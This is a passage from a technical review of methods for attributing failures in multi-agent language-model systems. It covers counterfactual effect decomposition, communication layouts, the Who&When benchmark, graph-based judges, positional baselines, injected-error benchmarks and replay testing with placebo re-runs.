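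The analysis of the sepsis simulation covered 9,197 alternatives to actions taken in runs where treatment failed, each of which would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The average effect through the clinician fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached 0 when the clinician accepted every recommendation. Even at fairly high trust (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), nearly 40% of the selected AI actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. Many recommendations that looked much better would therefore have helped mainly by prompting the clinician to act differently. The results were similar under five other orders. However, the clinician was a simulated policy, and real clinicians may respond less predictably.

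A follow-up divides the whole effect of an action. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that the total effect equals the effect through all the agents' later actions minus a "reverse" effect through the state of the world. In the notation of the claims example:

Total effect = [Y(d, A(d′)) − Y(d, A(d))] − [Y(d, A(d′)) − Y(d′, A(d′))]

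The term Y(d, A(d′)) cancels, so the two parts always give the right total. For the refused draft, the formula gives 0 − (0 − 1) = 1, which assigns the whole effect to the draft. Subtracting in the other order would assign it all to the clerk. So when an effect required two changes together, the formula divides it by convention.

In one failed sepsis treatment, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. The method splits this 0.82 into 0.374 from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards and 0.446 from the change in the patient. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the 0.374 between the AI and the clinician, because their separate effects may not add up to their combined effect.

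Another experiment, in which a language model planned for two simulated actors delivering objects, shows a weakness of this division. The researchers forced one actor to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, so the planner sent it to the green delivery point. The planner received a score of 0 and the actor received the agents' entire share. When the method lets only the planner's actions change, the actor repeats its original moves, so the new instruction has no effect. When it lets the actor's actions change, they already reflect the new instruction. The score therefore identifies the agent whose actions directly produced the effect, and an engineer who relied on it could overlook the agent that gave the instruction.

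### Changing links while keeping the members

The interventions so far change what an agent does. An engineer can also keep every agent's model, instructions and tools the same and change who reads whose work, in three basic ways. Cutting a link removes one agent's output from another's input, adding a link puts it there, and reordering changes which outputs exist when each agent acts. An engineer who cuts a link must also choose what the receiving agent sees instead. An empty message, a standard message and last week's message may all produce different behaviour, just as a removal score differs from a replacement score.

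Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If we add links so that the second and third agents see the first agent's answer and copy it, the majority is right only when the first agent is, which is 80% of the time. Each agent's own answer is still right 80% of the time, so testing each agent's accuracy would reveal no difference. The arrangement causes the loss of 9.6 percentage points in the majority's accuracy.

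Leave-one-out would miss this loss. If the engineer cuts only the link to the third agent, the first two still agree on every question and outvote it, so the team stays at 80%. The same happens if the engineer cuts only the other link. Each link scores 0, although cutting both restores the team to 89.6%.

Whether the links do harm depends on how accurate each agent is. Suppose one of three agents is right 95% of the time and the other two 80%. Their majority vote is right 94.4% of the time if they answer independently, and 95% if the other two copy the more accurate one. Cutting the links may not make the agents independent if they share a base model.

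### Experiments with different layouts

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five layouts on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One layout was a single agent. In the *independent* layout, several agents worked separately and software joined their outputs. In the *decentralised* layout, agents debated until they agreed. In the *centralised* layout, an orchestrator gave out work and combined the results. The *hybrid* layout added direct messages between workers. Prompts, tools and the total computing budget were the same throughout. One model was withdrawn before the last two task sets, which left 260 of the 270 possible combinations of model, layout and task set.

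The best layout depended heavily on the task. This table shows the single agent's success rate and each team's relative change from it, averaged over models:

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% | +73.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% | −39.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% | −2.1% |

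Kim and colleagues found a plausible reason in the traces. Financial questions split into parts, such as regulatory news and company filings, that agents can research at the same time. A Minecraft task might need only a recipe search, a move and a crafting step. Minecraft teams gave separate agents jobs such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and used their budget on messages about it. Averaged over all six sets, teams did about as well as single agents (−0.3%).

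These results are good evidence for someone choosing how to spend a fixed budget, but they don't isolate the effect of the links. Hybrid teams took 44 turns on average and single agents took 7, so each hybrid turn had a smaller share of the budget. The centralised layout also adds a new member, the orchestrator. Comparing independent with decentralised teams comes closer to a pure change of links, and average success was 37.0% for independent teams and 47.7% for decentralised ones. But these teams also combined answers differently, since independent teams had no vote, so the experiment doesn't test the majority-vote example.

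The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the traces, not how often teams failed. Based on the average success rates, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. The amplification measure also didn't significantly predict performance by itself once the analysis included other features of the teams.

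Coordination measures added little to Kim and colleagues' predictions of success rates. A formula based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in combinations not used to fit it. Adding coordination measures such as message density raised this to 36.3%, and the full formula reached 37.3%. The full formula still picked the best layout for 87% of the unseen combinations, compared with 54% for a formula based only on ability. Those combinations came from the same six task sets as the fitting data, so the formula will probably be less accurate on new kinds of task.

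Another approach is to classify failures after they happen. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes the MAST dataset as more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven software frameworks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, across more than 200 traces, specification problems made up 41.8% of failures, misalignment between agents 36.9%, and problems with checking the work 21.3%.

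The misalignment group, at 36.9% of failures, includes some kinds that an agent can produce alone, so that figure isn't the share of failures that the links caused. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to its own system, lists two of these, drifting off the task and acting against one's own stated reasoning, alongside ignoring another agent's input. Even when an agent ignores a message, the remedy might be a better model instead of a different link.

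The arrangement of agents affects which failures are possible. MAST comes from systems whose agents share a workspace, and *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that three of its failures, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one forecast in which mutual criticism suppressed a correct minority view, and another in which later stages of a pipeline accepted weak evidence without checking it. Each forecast is a single case, so they don't show how often either problem happens.

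Cemri and colleagues conclude that better base models won't be enough to prevent all these failures. They also tried clearer roles and different orchestration, but *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that these changes weren't enough either.

### Does the arrangement matter more than the members?

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that interaction topology determines whether a system is safe. They use the term to mean who sees whose work, in what order, and how the system combines the results. They also argue that training each model to behave well doesn't make the system behave well, and that larger models make the problem worse. They therefore want regulators to require tests under several topologies before deployment.

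The evidence comes from 5,760 artificial loan applications. Four agents on the same base model played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. They either worked in a chain, where each agent saw all earlier opinions and the last one made the decision, or worked separately, with a judge combining their opinions. Across the 24 possible orders of the chain, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and from 71.5% to 93.2% with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives narrower ranges, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but all of them are large enough to matter to an applicant.

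The experiment supports testing more than one order, but not the claim that arrangement matters instead of the model, because the larger model reduced the range from 59 points to about 22. Bajaj and colleagues reply that larger models agree with earlier opinions more than 99.9% of the time and almost never correct them. But agents using the same model might also agree that often when working separately, so high agreement alone doesn't show that they are copying.

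Their approval rates for the two layouts show the difficulty more clearly:

| Model | Chain, average over orders | Separate agents and a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.1% | 81.7% |

Switching from the chain to the judge raises approvals by 16.9 points with the small model and lowers them by 1.4 with the large one. Switching from the small model to the large one raises approvals by 1.7 points in the chain and lowers them by 16.6 under the judge. A reader who saw only the top row would attribute the 98.3% approval rate to the layout, and one who saw only the right-hand column would attribute it to the model. Changing either one prevents that rate, so both explanations can be true.

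Even the effect of order depends on the agents themselves. If all four had the same model and instructions, swapping them would change nothing. Order matters here because a risk manager and a consumer advocate judge the same application differently, and because the role placed last makes the final decision.

Replacing one member can also matter as much as changing the layout. Kim and colleagues tested mixed teams on web research questions. With strong Anthropic models throughout, a centralised team scored 0.32 and a decentralised one 0.37. Giving the centralised team's orchestrator a weaker model raised its score to 0.42. However, mixed centralised teams did worse on average in a wider check of 13 combinations, so the direction of the effect isn't reliable. Accuracy and ethics scores also changed in Lu and colleagues' replacement experiments, which kept the layout fixed.

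Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that researchers should study how agents' traits and their interactions combine. They take this position from the old debate in psychology over whether personality or situation explains behaviour. It is the most plausible position, and it fits Bajaj and colleagues' numbers better than their own more dramatic claim does.

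A fair comparison would test every chosen set of members in every chosen arrangement, on the same tasks and with the same total budget. It would need a measure of good decisions, because a higher approval rate can be better or worse depending on who gets the loans. It would also need similar numbers of alternatives for members and arrangements. The gap between the highest and lowest of 24 orders will usually be larger than the gap between two typical orders, so comparing that larger gap with the difference between only two models biases the result towards arrangement. The size of each change also matters, because replacing a tiny model with a huge one could make members look decisive in almost any system.

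No such comparison could establish that arrangement matters more in general, because the answer depends on which alternatives it includes, but it could help with a specific choice. Suppose the claims desk can afford either of two models for its checker and can place the fraud check before or after the draft. Running all four versions on the same few hundred claims would show which combination of model and order gives the most correct payments.

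## Naming the decisive step by reading the record

After a failed run, an engineer usually has a single trace and needs to know where to look in it. Failure attribution means naming the component and the step responsible for the failure. Most automatic methods have a language model read the trace and name them, without rerunning anything.

### What counts as the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most of these methods use. They write τ for the trace of a run in which one agent acts at each step, and Z(τ) for the result, which is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. We replace its action with a correct one, keep every earlier step as it was, and let the later steps change. If the result is τ(i, t), the mistake is decisive when:

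Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0

If correcting any one of several mistakes would have saved the run, the decisive step is the earliest of them.

On the claims desk, if only the first tool returned an outdated policy, that tool's output is the decisive step. If both tools returned outdated policies, the decisive step is the draft, even though the drafting agent only used what it received.

That last answer depends on what Zhang and colleagues mean when they write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If they mean that later agents respond to the correction as they normally would, the answer is the draft. If they mean that every later step becomes correct, then correcting the first tool's output also makes the second tool return a current policy, and the answer is the first tool's output. On this second reading, the first mistake in a failed run is always the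 decisive one, even if it was harmless and another agent had already corrected it. The first reading is closer to what an engineer wants to know, but nobody can apply it with certainty by reading a trace, because it requires predicting how the agents would have behaved.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed traces in a benchmark called Who&When. The tasks are real-world questions that require web searches, files or calculations. Of these traces, 126 come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled separately for each question, and they have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents, and the longest has 130 steps.

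Three experts labelled each trace with one agent, one step and a reason. They discussed the cases they were unsure about until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the traces. The procedure didn't include correcting an action and rerunning the system, so the labels record what the experts believed would have happened. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts also looked for the most severe mistake, which may not be the earliest decisive one.

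The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the labelled agent and step in three ways:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

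Reading the whole record at once was best for naming the agent, with 51% to 55% correct. Reading step by step was usually best for naming the step, with top scores of 25.5% on the algorithm-generated traces and 8.8% on the hand-crafted ones. Later papers often quote these two figures together, but the model had the correct answer to the question when it scored 25.5% and did not have it when it scored 8.8%. Without the answer, the 25.5% score dropped to 15.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the answer helped in every case, though two of their six step scores were slightly higher without it.

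All three methods did worse on longer traces and got almost no steps right in traces of 93 steps or more. Combining two methods helped a little. When the model first named the agent from the whole trace and then went through only that agent's steps, it found 12.3% of the decisive steps in the hand-crafted traces but used 149,000 tokens per trace.

The totals for each agent were more reliable than the judgments about individual failures. In the hand-crafted system, all three methods attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as did the experts. These totals may be enough for a team deciding which agent to improve first.

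Scores have risen a lot since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports naming the decisive step correctly in 55.2% of the algorithm-generated traces and 29.3% of the hand-crafted ones, without using the correct answer to the task. The first figure beats the previous best of 51.6% by about four traces. The second, 17 of 58 traces, equals the best earlier results. A method called FAMAS reached 41.4% on the hand-crafted traces, but it had the correct answer and ran each task repeatedly.

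Better models account for most of the rise. In 2025, GPT-4o found 13.5% of the decisive steps in the algorithm-generated traces when it read each trace all at once and without the answer. Claude Opus 5 finds 46.4% under the same conditions. Bakish and colleagues' method adds another 9 percentage points. Some of the models' improvement may not reflect skill, because the traces and labels have been public since 2025 and newer models could have seen them in training.

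### Turning the trace into a graph

A judge that reads a trace from top to bottom tends to notice an error where it becomes visible, which may be many steps after it began. Several recent methods therefore first have a language model draw a graph of the trace, so the judge can follow an error back to its source.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* introduces one such method, CHIEF, which works in six stages:

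1. A language model divides the trace into subtasks, using two worked examples from similar questions as a guide, and checks the division against the trace.
2. For each agent in a subtask, it summarises what the agent observed, thought, did and produced.
3. It draws arrows between consecutive subtasks, between agents within a subtask, and between steps where the output of one becomes the input of another. The first two kinds come with notes on which upstream error would lead to which downstream one.
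4. It writes a checklist for each subtask, with a goal, preconditions, the evidence to check and the criteria for success.
5. Starting from the last subtask, it compares what happened with the checklists. It picks out the subtasks that went wrong, then the agents at fault within them, then the steps.
6. It chooses one of the remaining steps, giving less weight to errors that an earlier step explains or that an agent later corrected.

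The last stage has a special rule for loops. In one example, a planning agent asks for a shop that is open 24 hours and offers self-service printing. The web agent ignores "self-service", the planner restates the condition, and the web agent ignores it again. CHIEF attributes the failure to the web agent, but would have attributed it to the planner if the planner had kept giving the same failing instruction.

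In the Adaptive Influence Graph of Bakish and colleagues, an arrow means that a later piece of work reused something from an earlier one in a way connected with the failure. A language-model agent builds the graph by opening parts of the trace and grouping steps into nodes. On each arrow, it notes what the later work reused and how this went wrong. Software then checks the shape of the graph, a model checks its content against the trace, and another agent makes repairs, for up to three rounds. The graph has to be connected, so the builder may add an arrow only to join a node to the rest.

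A reading agent then starts from a suspicious node and works backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier node only if the original trace confirms the error described on the arrow. It stops when no incoming arrow explains what went wrong. For a wrong payment, it might move from the approval to the draft because the clerk reused the draft's amount, then to the first search tool because the draft reused the policy from that tool.

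*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions for an arrow. A language model first lists every step that looks like a deviation, however minor. The method draws an arrow from step p to a later step q only if the model judges that q would not have happened without p and that p was enough to cause q. The model then proposes a decisive step and searches the graph in both directions from it. To evaluate a candidate step i, the method joins a corrected version of steps 1 to i to the original version of the remaining steps, simulates the outcome and measures how close the result is to the correct answer. *DCFA* reports improving step accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier methods.

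Both parts of DCFA can go wrong at the claims desk. If both tools return outdated policies and either one alone is enough to make the draft wrong, neither tool passes the first condition, so the graph has no arrow from either tool to the draft. The evaluation of candidates can go wrong because the original later steps responded to uncorrected work. For example, a corrected draft for $400 might be followed by the checker's original comment on a draft for $900.

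A language model infers every arrow in these three kinds of graph. None of the methods changes an upstream step and reruns the system to see whether the downstream step changes. CHIEF's arrows between steps are the easiest to check, since a reader can see whether the same data appears in both places, but an agent can receive data without using it. The analysis that CHIEF and DCFA call "counterfactual" is a language model's prediction of what would have happened. The judges in Lu and colleagues' experiments often wrongly predicted how a team would do without one of its agents. The effect of correcting a single step may be easier to predict, but readers can't assume that these predictions are reliable.

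Ma and colleagues (2025) rely less on a model's judgment. Bakish and colleagues describe their method, CDC-MAS, as using a fixed rule to work out which steps depend on which data and then applying constraint-based causal discovery. Such algorithms remove the arrow between two variables that are statistically independent once certain other variables are held fixed. This tests the arrows against data, but the data are observational, so a hidden common cause, such as a shared base model, can still produce wrong arrows. With GPT-4o, the method found 36.0% of the decisive steps in the algorithm-generated traces and 18.2% in the hand-crafted ones.

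### How much the graphs help

Bakish and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 5 the same 125 algorithm-generated traces in five forms:

| What the model read | Decisive steps found |
|---|---|
| The original trace | 46.4% |
| The trace with each agent's consecutive steps grouped together | 48.8% |
| A graph with one node for each of these groups | 52.0% |
| An adaptive graph, read in one go | 50.4% |
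| An adaptive graph, explored by an agent | 55.2% |

The first and last rows differ by 11 traces, and neighbouring rows differ by only two to six, so the order of the middle rows could easily change if the tests were repeated. The adaptive graph was useful only when an agent could explore it. None of the five tests had an agent explore the original trace, so they don't show how much of the last improvement came from the graph and how much from the exploring.

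Grouping the steps improved accuracy much more for two other models, from 20.6% to 48.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 19.8% to 45.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Grouping adds no new information, and its only arrows show the order of events. For these two models, the layout of the trace therefore affected accuracy more than anything a causal graph added.

The researchers also report that 84% of their answers on the algorithm-generated traces were within three steps of the correct step. These traces have at most ten steps, and a window of three steps either side can cover seven of them, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues left these traces out of their own test of near misses for this reason.

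CHIEF's tests, in which the model had the correct answer, suggest that a graph isn't enough by itself. On the algorithm-generated traces, the model found 13.5% of the decisive steps when it read the trace all at once, 24.6% when it read the graph without the later stages, and 52.0% with the full method. On the hand-crafted traces, the graph alone reduced the share of agents correctly named from 50.0% to 37.9%, perhaps because it gave the model too much to read.

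A stronger model may not need CHIEF's graph. When Bakish and colleagues ran CHIEF with Claude Opus 5, it found 45.2% of the decisive steps in the algorithm-generated traces and 19.0% in the hand-crafted ones. Opus 5 found slightly more, 46.4% and 22.4%, when it read the whole original trace at once. The comparison may be unfair to CHIEF, which was a competing method in their study and used instructions not written for Opus 5. The result is still a good reason to try the plain trace first, especially since CHIEF uses about three times as many tokens.

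### Scores that need no reading

A judge can also score well without understanding the trace if the decisive step tends to fall in the same place. Suppose the decisive step is the last one in 60 of 100 failed traces. Someone who always names the last step is right 60% of the time, so a judge that reads every trace and scores 55% has not shown any skill.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, therefore measure the gain over a positional rule:

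gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

Each of their positional rules always names the first, the middle or the last step. They choose the best rule on a random half of the traces and measure its accuracy on the other half, so that the selection doesn't inflate the measured accuracy. They repeat this many times.

They tried this on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail tasks in which one agent with tools serves a customer. On three sets of failed runs by Llama models, a rule that always named the last step as the decisive one was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. No method they tested did as well, including a GPT-4o judge that read each run. On two sets from other models, the rule was right only 15% and 41% of the time.

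These figures are high because of how the researchers labelled the runs. An airline or retail task succeeds if the database ends up in the right state, so software can check after each step whether making the correct changes from there would still produce that state. The label goes to the first step after which they wouldn't. In most failures no such step exists, because the agent stops or hands the customer to a human while the task could still be completed. The label then goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

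In a larger set of runs, this replay of database changes verified a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. Among the 38 failures that had a verified step and were suitable for the test, the best positional rule was right 44.2% of the time. Random guessing was right almost as often, 42.5% of the time, because the runs are short.

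The other 530 failures may still have had a decisive step in Zhang and colleagues' sense. The replay looks for the step after which success became impossible, whereas their decisive step is a mistake whose correction would have brought success. An agent that hands over a customer too early leaves the task recoverable, so the handover doesn't meet the replay's test, but the run might have succeeded if the agent had continued. On the claims desk, an outdated policy can be corrected at any time before payment, so the replay would always pick a step near the payment. The share of failures with a verified step also varied, from none for one model on airline tasks to 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks in a related benchmark.

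A judge's answer can also differ from the label simply because the two are based on different definitions of the decisive step. When Naagarajan and Streif told a judge that giving up counts as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another. Most benchmark scores don't separate these disagreements from misreadings of the run.

### Which methods keep an advantage on Who&When

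Guessing by position works less well on Who&When, where the experts' labels are spread through the traces. Always naming the first step gives the right answer for 15.9% of the algorithm-generated traces, and always naming the last does so for 12.1% of the hand-crafted ones. Naagarajan and Streif subtracted these figures from the published scores of several methods. RAFFLES has one model propose a step and others check the proposal against separate criteria. CORRECT gives the judge lessons from traces that experts have labelled, and AgenTracer is a model trained for the task. The table gives each method's accuracy, followed in brackets by its gain over guessing by position, in percentage points. "Uncertain" means that the 95% interval for the gain includes zero.

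| Method | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6% (+35.7) | 27.6% (+15.5) |
| CHIEF | Not included | 29.3% (+17.2) |
| AgenTracer, without the correct answer | 37.3% (+21.4) | 20.7% (+8.6, uncertain) |
| CORRECT | 38.1% (+22.2) | 17.2% (+5.1, uncertain) |
| Best of the 2025 methods | 25.4% (+9.5, uncertain) | 8.6% (−3.4, uncertain) |

On the algorithm-generated traces, the later methods clearly do more than exploit position. The evidence is weaker on the hand-crafted traces, where even CHIEF's interval runs from 2 to 31 points. The table doesn't include Adaptive Influence Graphs, but the same subtraction gives them a gain of about 39 points on the algorithm-generated traces and 17 on the hand-crafted ones.

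A slightly better baseline is to always name the second step without reading the trace. This is right for 26.0% of the algorithm-generated traces, just above the best 2025 method. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT still score higher. The size of a gain therefore depends on which rules the researcher compares against.

Some judges still do well after the correction. Two language models asked to find the first wrong step in written solutions to maths problems both beat the positional rules on all four sets of problems, by 9 to 33 points. But none of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves on agents' traces showed a reliable gain over those rules. One of them, the original Who&When code with a small model, found 15.1% of the decisive steps in the algorithm-generated traces, slightly fewer than always naming the first step would.

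### Failures with no single decisive step

A more basic objection to these benchmarks is that many failures don't have one decisive step. Suppose an agent enters the wrong amount and the wrong bank account for a payment, in separate steps. If the later steps stay the same, correcting either mistake alone still leaves the payment wrong, so neither is decisive under Zhang and colleagues' definition. In TRAIL, a collection of 143 traces in which people marked every error they found, 81.1% of the traces contain more than one error, and the average is about four. An expert who names a single step has therefore often had to choose among several errors, though these figures don't measure how many of the errors affected the result.

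In reply, Wang and colleagues widen the definition so that, if no single correction is enough, the decisive step is the one whose correction reduces the failure most. This works when a result can be partly right, such as a report with five correct figures out of six. In the payment example, someone would have to decide whether sending the right amount to the wrong account is better than sending the wrong amount to the right account.

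Another approach is to accept several answers. A 2026 benchmark by In and colleagues allows more than one defensible attribution for each failure, and the Aegis benchmark asks for the whole set of faulty agents in a conversation. This is more realistic, but without careful scoring a judge can do well by blaming every agent. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found this problem in Aegis, whose usual score gives partial credit for each agent correctly named. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on this measure, compared with 49.2% for blaming every agent. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, GPT-4.1 was right in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

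Some disagreements may come from missing evidence. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received, so a reader can't always tell whether an agent misread a document or never saw it. TraceElephant, the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, adds the inputs and tool records for each step, and its results suggest that full traces can change how well a method performs. On the claims desk, a full trace would show whether the drafting agent received one outdated policy or two, but if it received two, the failure would still be overdetermined.

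The newest approach is to insert errors deliberately. To build Who&When Pro, released in 2026, Liu and colleagues added an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step to cause a mistake, then let the run continue. They know where they inserted each error, so nobody has to infer its location from the trace, and they can produce thousands of examples. The text part of the benchmark has 6,257 traces from eight agent systems.

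### Injected errors that give themselves away

Injecting an error at a known step can still produce a poor test, because the injection can leave marks that natural errors lack. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step from its own words, without seeing the task or any other step, so it can't check a claim against what happened earlier. Yet it found the faulty step in all 311 traces from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and in 95.2% of those from a second system. GPT-4.1, which read the whole trace, found 58.8% of the errors in ALFAgent.

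The ALFAgent traces contain an even simpler clue, because the steps after the injected error were recorded without the agent's written reasoning. Choosing the last step with reasoning gives the right answer in 310 of the 311 traces.

To test whether judges use a clue in the data, the point where the reasoning stops, Xu and Gao moved it by adding plausible reasoning to the steps after the error. They left the error itself unchanged. The scores of two ordinary judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, fell by 4 and 9 percentage points. Models that the researchers had trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100% on the original traces but lost between 31 and 99 points on the altered ones, because they had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped. A developer choosing by benchmark score would have picked these models over GPT-4.1 and probably been disappointed with their performance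 on real failures.

The classifier may also succeed because the faulty step states its mistake so plainly that a careful reader would recognise it from that step alone. Xu and Gao accept that their tests can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the classifier detects traces left by the injection. Rewording the faulty step hardly affected the ordinary judges, which suggests that they were not relying on its exact phrasing.

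A third benchmark, AFTraj, contains both injected and natural failures. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads only the current step each found the faulty step in 82 of its 163 failures. But the classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. They tied only because two-thirds of the failures were injected. Part of the difference may come from the subject matter, since every programming failure was injected. Even so, anyone choosing a judge for the claims desk should compare candidates on failures that the desk produced by itself. Injected errors could mislead the comparison, just as errors planted at random gave the wrong miss rate for the desk's checker.

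## Testing a diagnosis by running it again

A language model that reads a trace can only predict what would have happened if one step had been different. An engineer who can restore the run to the moment before that step can test the prediction with a replay, which means changing only that step and letting the run continue.

One successful replay proves little, because the run might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The engineer also needs placebo re-runs, which start from the same point with nothing changed and show how often the run recovers by itself.

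### Replay with a placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to score diagnoses of failed runs. Their procedure is:

1. Choose a step t and a replacement action a′.
2. Restore everything to its state just before step t.
3. Carry out a′, let the same agent continue by itself to the end, and record whether it succeeds. Do this k times.
4. Restore the same state again, carry out the original action aₜ, and let the agent continue. Do this k times as well.
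5. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

If Yⱼ is 1 when continuation j succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score is:

gain = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Canale and Soulis call this gain "causal repair" and use k = 5. In one of their failed runs, an agent in a simulated online shop had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds, then sent the customer an email that did not pass the final check. Thirteen language models read the trace, and each proposed one replacement action:

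| Step changed | Replacement action | Success with the change | Success with the original action | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A different email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 43 | A different email (two models) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up an order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up another order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | A larger refund (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

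Ten runs are too few to measure a gain of 60 points precisely. For 4 successes in 5 runs against 1 in 5, the 95% interval for the gain is about 0 to 83 points. With the same success rates over 50 runs each, it would be about 42 to 72 points.

The more steps an engineer tests, the more likely it is that one will show a large gain by chance. Suppose a failed run has 66 steps, the average in this benchmark, and every continuation has a 20% chance of success whatever the engineer changes. With five replays and five placebo re-runs per step, there is a 77% chance that at least one step shows a gain of 60 percentage points or more. The search would also take 660 runs. It makes more sense for the engineer to test only one or two steps, proposed by a judge that has read the trace, and to repeat any test that shows a large gain with fresh runs.

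The placebo has to start from the same step as the correction, because the chance of recovery changes along the run. In the table, the original action led to success in three of five runs from step 42 but in one of five from step 43. Without the placebo, the larger refund at step 42 would look useless, when it may have done harm. Across the benchmark, agents that repeated their own action at a randomly chosen step succeeded 27.7% of the time.

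A correction could also succeed because it gives the agent instructions. Someone who has read the whole failed run could write the rest of the solution into a message. Canale and Soulis limit this by allowing only one action and by deleting or shortening the free text in it.

### Causal Agent Replay

A placebo re-run keeps the original action at the chosen step. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, instead lets the agent make the decision at that step again. Shah treats the run as a structural causal model:

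- sₖ is everything the agent has to go on at step k: its instructions, its tools and all earlier messages.
- aₖ is its action, which the language model draws at random from its policy, π(· | sₖ).
- oₖ is the result that the tool returns.
- y is the outcome, scored from 0 to 1.

An engineer can intervene on such a run in five ways:

- **Resample.** The agent decides again from the same state.
- **Action.** The engineer forces a particular action.
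- **Observation.** The engineer replaces a tool's result.
- **Context.** The engineer edits the earlier messages that the agent sees.
- **Policy.** A different model takes over from this step on.

On the claims desk, the engineer can intervene on an action by forcing a correct draft, or on an observation by giving the drafter the current policy instead of the outdated one. After each intervention, the agent makes all later decisions itself, so the outcome can vary. The engineer therefore repeats the continuation many times and compares how often the outcome is bad.

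To find the step that mattered, Shah resamples each step in turn while keeping the earlier ones fixed. This also changes all the later steps, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one step. Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides whether to refund it and writes a confirmation. It wrongly decides to refund 60% of the time, and it did so in the failed run. Resampling the decision makes 60% of the new runs bad instead of 100%. Resampling the lookup has the same effect, even though the lookup made no difference, because the decision is resampled too. Resampling the confirmation changes nothing because the refund has already gone out.

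Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still has an effect, meaning that the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero. In this example, that step is the decision. Shah calls it the point of commitment because resampling a later step no longer rescues the run.

This rule finds the last chance to avoid the failure, while Zhang and colleagues' definition finds the earliest mistake whose correction would have avoided it. If the clerk on the claims desk approves half of all wrong drafts, Shah's rule selects the clerk's approval, even when the trouble began with an outdated policy. The answer also depends on the number of runs, because with few runs the interval at the true step may include zero, and the rule then moves to an earlier step.

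Resampling also can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the drafter's base model always misreads a certain clause, a hundred new drafts will all contain the same error, and the draft will seem to have no effect. Replacing the draft with a correct one would reveal its effect.

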